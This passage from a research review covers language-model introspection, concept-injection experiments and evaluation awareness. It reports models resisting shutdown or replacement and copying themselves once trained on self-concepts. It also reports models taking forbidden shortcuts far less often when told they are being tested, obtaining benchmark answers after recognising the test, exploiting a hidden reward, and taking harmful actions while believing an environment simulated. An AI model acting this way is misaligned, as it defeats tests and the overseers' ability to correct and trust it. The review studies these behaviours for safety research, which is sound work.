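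An outsider could do equally well on this second test without seeing any activations, so the models' success is not evidence of privileged access. The comparison doesn't prove that the models used the text alone, nor does it show that they were poor at the task, since the classifiers learned from several hundred examples and the models saw 30.

### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They used a separately trained tool that breaks each layer's computation into many features, each responding to a particular pattern. They found two groups of features that act in sequence.

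The features in the later group, called gates, push the model towards its default answer, "No". The most important one, in layer 45, is most active when nothing has been injected. The earlier group, called evidence carriers, responds to injected patterns and suppresses the gates. Some carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to more general signs, including words that mark surprise. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model can report an injection instead.

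The experimenters tested this account by changing the features directly. When they reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers during an injection roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. No small group of carriers was essential, because hundreds of thousands each contributed a little.

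This mechanism helps explain why false alarms are rare while missed injections are common. It also counts against the idea that some concepts merely resemble "yes". If an injected pattern v changed the score for "yes" over "no" by w·v, where w is a fixed direction, the opposite pattern would change it by −w·v, so v and −v could not both produce a "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. Gemma detected both injections in 23% of pairs, so a single "yes" direction cannot be the whole explanation.

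Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. When the experimenters supplied the "yes", correct naming fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, drawn from behaviour alone, that detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* questions one part of the method, because the tool only approximates the model's layers and its features may not match the model's actual computation. The paper studied attention heads directly and also found that different components had different roles. A group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. The experimenters tested this by combining outputs from two runs that had injections at different positions. They copied the 32 heads' output from the first run and the later heads'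 output from the second. The models named the second run's position about 38% to 40% of the time and the first run's position 3% to 5% of the time.

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much. The tasks may explain the difference, since reporting a position requires the model to carry information from one part of the text to another, which attention heads do. Singh and colleagues cite the work on Gemma as a first step towards the mechanistic evidence they want. That work shows that the model's report depends on its internal state, but not that the model represents that state as its own.

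### What post-training adds and hides

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved after each stage of training. The model could not distinguish the two kinds of trial after supervised fine-tuning. It first distinguished them after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

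The experimenters repeated this step on the fine-tuned version with 5,000 pairs, measuring success as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. DPO scored +14.4 percentage points, while training only on the better replies scored −13.5, so the ability seems to depend on the comparison between replies. It still appeared when they left out any one type of data. Nobody had trained the model to detect injections, and Macar and colleagues do not know why DPO produces this ability.

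Post-training can also make a model deny changes it could otherwise report. When Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that when the model learned to refuse requests, it also learned to deny having thoughts.

They also trained a single vector on correct reports for 400 concepts and added it to the model's activations. This raised detection on 100 new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. The vector was the same in every trial, so it could not contain the answers. They cite work by Rivera and Africa in which small adapters trained for the task detected up to 95.5% of injections.

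Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that weakened towards the final layers. When the experimenters added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

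The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers gave 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without it. If all nine were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, about three times as much. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no relevant internal signal.

### From a momentary change to a lasting fact

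Concept injection provides some of the best evidence that models can have privileged access to a fact about themselves, but that fact is very limited. In the clearest cases, a model reports that its current state is unusual and sometimes names the injected concept. Lindsey suggests that even these reports may come from several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect internal states.

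The detection mechanism in Gemma also seems poorly suited to lasting facts, because it responds when activations depart from what is normal in the context. A model's number of layers is part of every computation it performs, so it causes no such departure. Most effects of pretraining, such as the slight change one text made to the weights, are likewise part of what the model normally computes. Naming an injected concept doesn't reveal anything about architecture either, since models with quite different designs can do it.

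Fine-tuning is the closest link between the two kinds of fact. Experimenters can give a model a tendency by training one constant vector, which acts like a permanent injection, and the model can sometimes describe that tendency. Lindsey and Macar et al. both suggest that the mechanisms may be related. However, the vector might affect the model's answer directly, without the model detecting anything unusual. Researchers could test this in Gemma by adding such a vector and checking whether it suppresses the gates and whether resetting the gates changes the model's description.

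In the injection studies, researchers have asked models whether a change occurred, what concept it involved and where in the text it was. Asking at which layer the change was made would be closer to a question about architecture. If experimenters chose the layer at random, the answer would not be in any document, and the model would need some information about the order of its own computation. Even a model that could tell that a change was made a third of the way through its network would not necessarily know whether the network had 30 layers or 60.

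## What self-knowledge adds to situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. A model may know that it is a language model, how developers train such models, and that its current task looks like a test, even if it cannot tell how many layers it has. This matters for safety because developers test models before releasing them, and a model that recognises the tests could behave differently during them than after release.

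### Three conditions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it meets three conditions. It knows how developers train, test and release models like itself, in about as much technical detail as a human engineer does. It can recognise which of these stages it is in, if they differ enough to tell apart. It also knows that these facts apply to itself. To illustrate the third condition, they imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

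An appendix turns the third condition into a test of behaviour. If the model's knowledge of itself and its situation implies that a certain output would earn the most reward, the model must produce that output. This is easier to measure than self-knowledge, but the result also depends on whether the model is willing to pursue reward. A model that knew which answer would score best but gave a more honest one would fail the test despite having the relevant knowledge.

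The first condition does not require privileged access, because the human engineer who sets the standard learned the same facts from documents and practice. For example, Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a published training method reinforces different behaviours. Anyone who had read the research could do the same.

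For the second condition, a model can compare the prompt with what it knows about tests. Its internal states might occasionally help. If it notices a concept injected into them, it has evidence of an experiment that someone reading the conversation would not have, but few tests involve such injections. A model also predicts texts it was trained on slightly better than other texts, but this is a weak clue even for outsiders who can measure it.

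The third condition requires a link between the documents and the model, such as its name or the fact that it is an AI assistant. The system prompt or post-training usually supplies this link. A model could therefore, in principle, meet all three conditions using only public documents, its training and clues in the prompt.

### An early experiment with a hidden reward

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether descriptions in the training data could help a model find a reward it would otherwise miss. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on descriptions of ten invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which speaks German. They fine-tuned control models on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin.

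Both groups then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each reply and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompt asked in English how Pangolin would review a certain film in one sentence. The score for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × German(y)

Here sentiment(y) rises from 0 to 1 as the review becomes more positive, and German(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt did not mention German.

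The control models learned to write very positive reviews and levelled off at a score of about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the models that had learned about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and had an average score of 9.16. German replies account for 8.8 of those points, which leaves an average sentiment score of only about 0.36, so these models had largely stopped writing positive reviews.

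The descriptions probably helped by making German replies more common at the start. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that a model sometimes gives. Training might never reward a model that answers in German once in a million attempts, but it would soon reward one that does so once in a hundred. After training, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named another chatbot, so the descriptions helped them find the reward but weren't needed to keep exploiting it.

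Success required little situational awareness. The descriptions did not mention the reward, and the prompt was about how Pangolin would reply, not how the model itself would. A model could therefore find the reward without knowing that it was in training, or even that it was a model.

### How much the text gives away

Showing transcripts to outside models can test whether clues in the text are enough to identify a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use of chatbots and coding agents. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each. One question was whether the conversation came from a benchmark, and another was whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

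The AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The models had only the text and their general knowledge, so these are enough to recognize tests fairly well.

The models also mistook real sessions for tests. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, using two questions per session. The answers pointed to a test 50% of the time for sessions by models from the judge's own company and 52% of the time for the others, so a shared developer hardly helped. However, the judges read finished transcripts, and a model might learn more from its internal states while doing the task. To check, an experimenter could ask a model partway through a task whether it is in a test, and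 ask an outside model the same question about the same text.

The style of the replies was a cue. Every judge rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote the session explained 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also mattered. For two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the task had a practical purpose but usually answered that the same transcripts came from a test. Both answers can be right, because some benchmarks use realistic tasks, but the effect of wording makes it hard to tell how confident a model is that it is in a test.

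In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's activations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The prompts themselves differed, so the activations may only reflect clues that any reader could see, and the result is not evidence of privileged access.

Some models have even identified which test they were taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and obtained the answers. A model can recognise a benchmark by name only if it has read about it, in training or during the task.

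### What models reveal during tests

Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. Developers therefore also check whether models mention being tested unprompted in their written reasoning. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write a new final turn while another model imitated the software tools. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also examined Astra's reasoning in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage.

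In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed an earlier model, o3, through a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

Anthropic uses activations as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this appears connected to a concrete choice.

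| Model | Setting | Evidence | Share showing awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, start and end of the training stage | Alignment tests | Written reasoning | 2%, then 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's environments | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
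| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits | Activations | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits | Activations | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | Activations | 43% |

Newer models show more awareness in every setting, but the rates are not comparable between settings. Astra's rate in Apollo's environments rose to 50.6% when it was allowed to reason for as long as possible. In the original staff conversations, which came from several models, the rate was only 0.76%. The simulation was still fairly realistic. A judge comparing Astra's new turns with the originals mistook the new one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for perfect imitations.

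An outsider could also notice most of the cues in the models' reasoning. In one test with a planted trap, Astra's reasoning was mainly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the trap was built. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in a simulation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 speculated about hidden tests and how a program might score its answers. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything related to safety tests. A model can therefore recognise a kind of test without identifying who is running it.

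Public documents do not explain why o3's rate rose, because it rose after pretraining. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to apply knowledge it already had, or just to mention tests more often. The increase was also selective. Awareness of alignment tests stayed at zero when o3 took capability tests, and in one scenario awareness grew only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform.

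A model may be aware of its situation without saying so in its written reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Mythos 5 did not always express its awareness in words. In one test of o3, reasoning about rewards and oversight fell from 55% of samples at the end of the capabilities stage to 3% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to less than 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model's motives had improved or it had stopped writing such thoughts down.

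### Estimating today's date

A model often has to infer the current date, another part of its situation. If the system prompt gives the date, the model can simply read it. Otherwise, it can start from its knowledge cutoff:

today = cutoff + delay before release + time since release

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model's cutoff is January 2026. It has learned from documents about earlier models that developers usually release a model 6 to 10 months after its cutoff and that people then use it for about a year. Today's date should then be between July 2026 and November 2027, and the middle of that range is March 2027.

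If the model wrongly believes that its cutoff is January 2025, the range moves back by a year and runs from July 2025 to November 2026, with March 2026 in the middle. If today is March 2027, even the latest date in that range is four months too early. Some models give cutoffs more than a year earlier than the ones researchers have measured.

Another mistake could partly cancel the error. For example, overestimating the release delay by three months would leave the estimate nine months early instead of twelve. Checking the supposed cutoff against remembered events is more reliable. If a model can recall news from December 2025, that is good evidence against a January 2025 cutoff, and it means the current date cannot be earlier than December 2025.

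An outsider with the same documents and a record of the model's answers could make the same estimate, so the model does not need privileged access. But a mistaken date could affect whether the model thinks it is being tested. If it believes the year is 2026, it might mistake a genuine email from 2027 for an error in a simulation.

### How beliefs about oneself change behaviour

Some of a model's beliefs about itself are closer to conventions than to facts such as its cutoff date. For example, a model's "I" could refer to its weights, the running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on each of these five meanings, producing 25 variants. Each variant learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and when that thing would cease to exist. The dialogues expressed no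 wishes, intentions or value judgements.

The experimenters then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one set, a maintainer proposed to end one thing, for example by deleting every copy of the weights, without affecting the quality of the work. In another, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical system or an unrelated one. The table shows the results averaged over the five models.

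| What "I" refers to | Change in rate of refusing to end it, in points | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |
| No trained self-concept | – | 47% | 58% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the variants became less likely to refuse proposals to end something they had *not* learned to identify with. Their choices also fit their self-concepts. The variants that identified with their weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights survived elsewhere, while those that identified with a running process usually refused both replacements, since either would end that process.

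Some self-concepts also affected choices about copies and successors. The four variants whose "I" could exist in several places approved making a copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, although the copy would not improve the work. The original models did so 15% of the time. When the models could decide how to train a more capable successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for the original models.

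Five copies of each of the five models had learned incompatible answers, and each copy's choices shifted to fit the answer it had learned. The models had therefore not discovered anything about themselves, which shows that a model's belief about itself can affect its behaviour even if the belief doesn't come from privileged access. However, Hao and Ho tested only choices in imagined situations, with one training run per variant. The models may partly have been giving the answer that seemed to fit their assigned role, and further training might remove the effect.

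### Help for auditors, trouble for tests

Accurate self-reports could help auditors find behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Introspection adapters have had some success at this, although they supply part of the reporting ability themselves. A model could also tell its developers when a task looks artificial, so they could improve the test or give its result less weight. Anthropic's guidelines, as cheema quotes them, encourage Claude to say when it suspects a test but to act as if the consequences may be real.

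The risk is that a model will behave well only when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task. When the prompt had a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task. It also shows how the model responded to being told about a test, not whether it could recognise one.

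Awareness of a test does not always explain good behaviour. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Unstated awareness could still have contributed to the difference. Apollo found much higher rates of test awareness in a short evaluation, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in that evaluation were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

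A model's mistaken beliefs about its situation can also be dangerous. Astra took harmful actions in simulated security tasks, and the AI Security Institute could not tell how much its belief that its surroundings were simulated had influenced them. The results would be less worrying if Astra would act this way only when that belief was correct. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

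Developers therefore need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how that suspicion changes its behaviour. They can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without the cue, as peralice did. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices but not whether it made them better or worse. The 27-point drop in Fable 5.2's cheating gives some reason to want that information, since the two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

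Cam proposes removing documents about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the pretraining data. This could help if models learn about tests mainly from public documents, but Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering would not remove the clues in the tests themselves, and an impossible task may look suspicious even to a model that has never read about that test. Filtering also would not remove what models learn about scoring during reinforcement learning.

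The self-knowledge that would help auditors is mostly different from the kind that would help a model recognise tests. Auditors would gain most from reports of hidden tendencies, which outsiders have trouble finding, whereas a model can usually recognise a test from the text. Training a model to report its tendencies therefore need not make it much better at recognising tests. One exception is tests in which researchers edit activations linked to awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues note that such edits can change safety-relevant behaviour, and a model that could reliably notice them would have evidence of a test that does not appear in the transcript.
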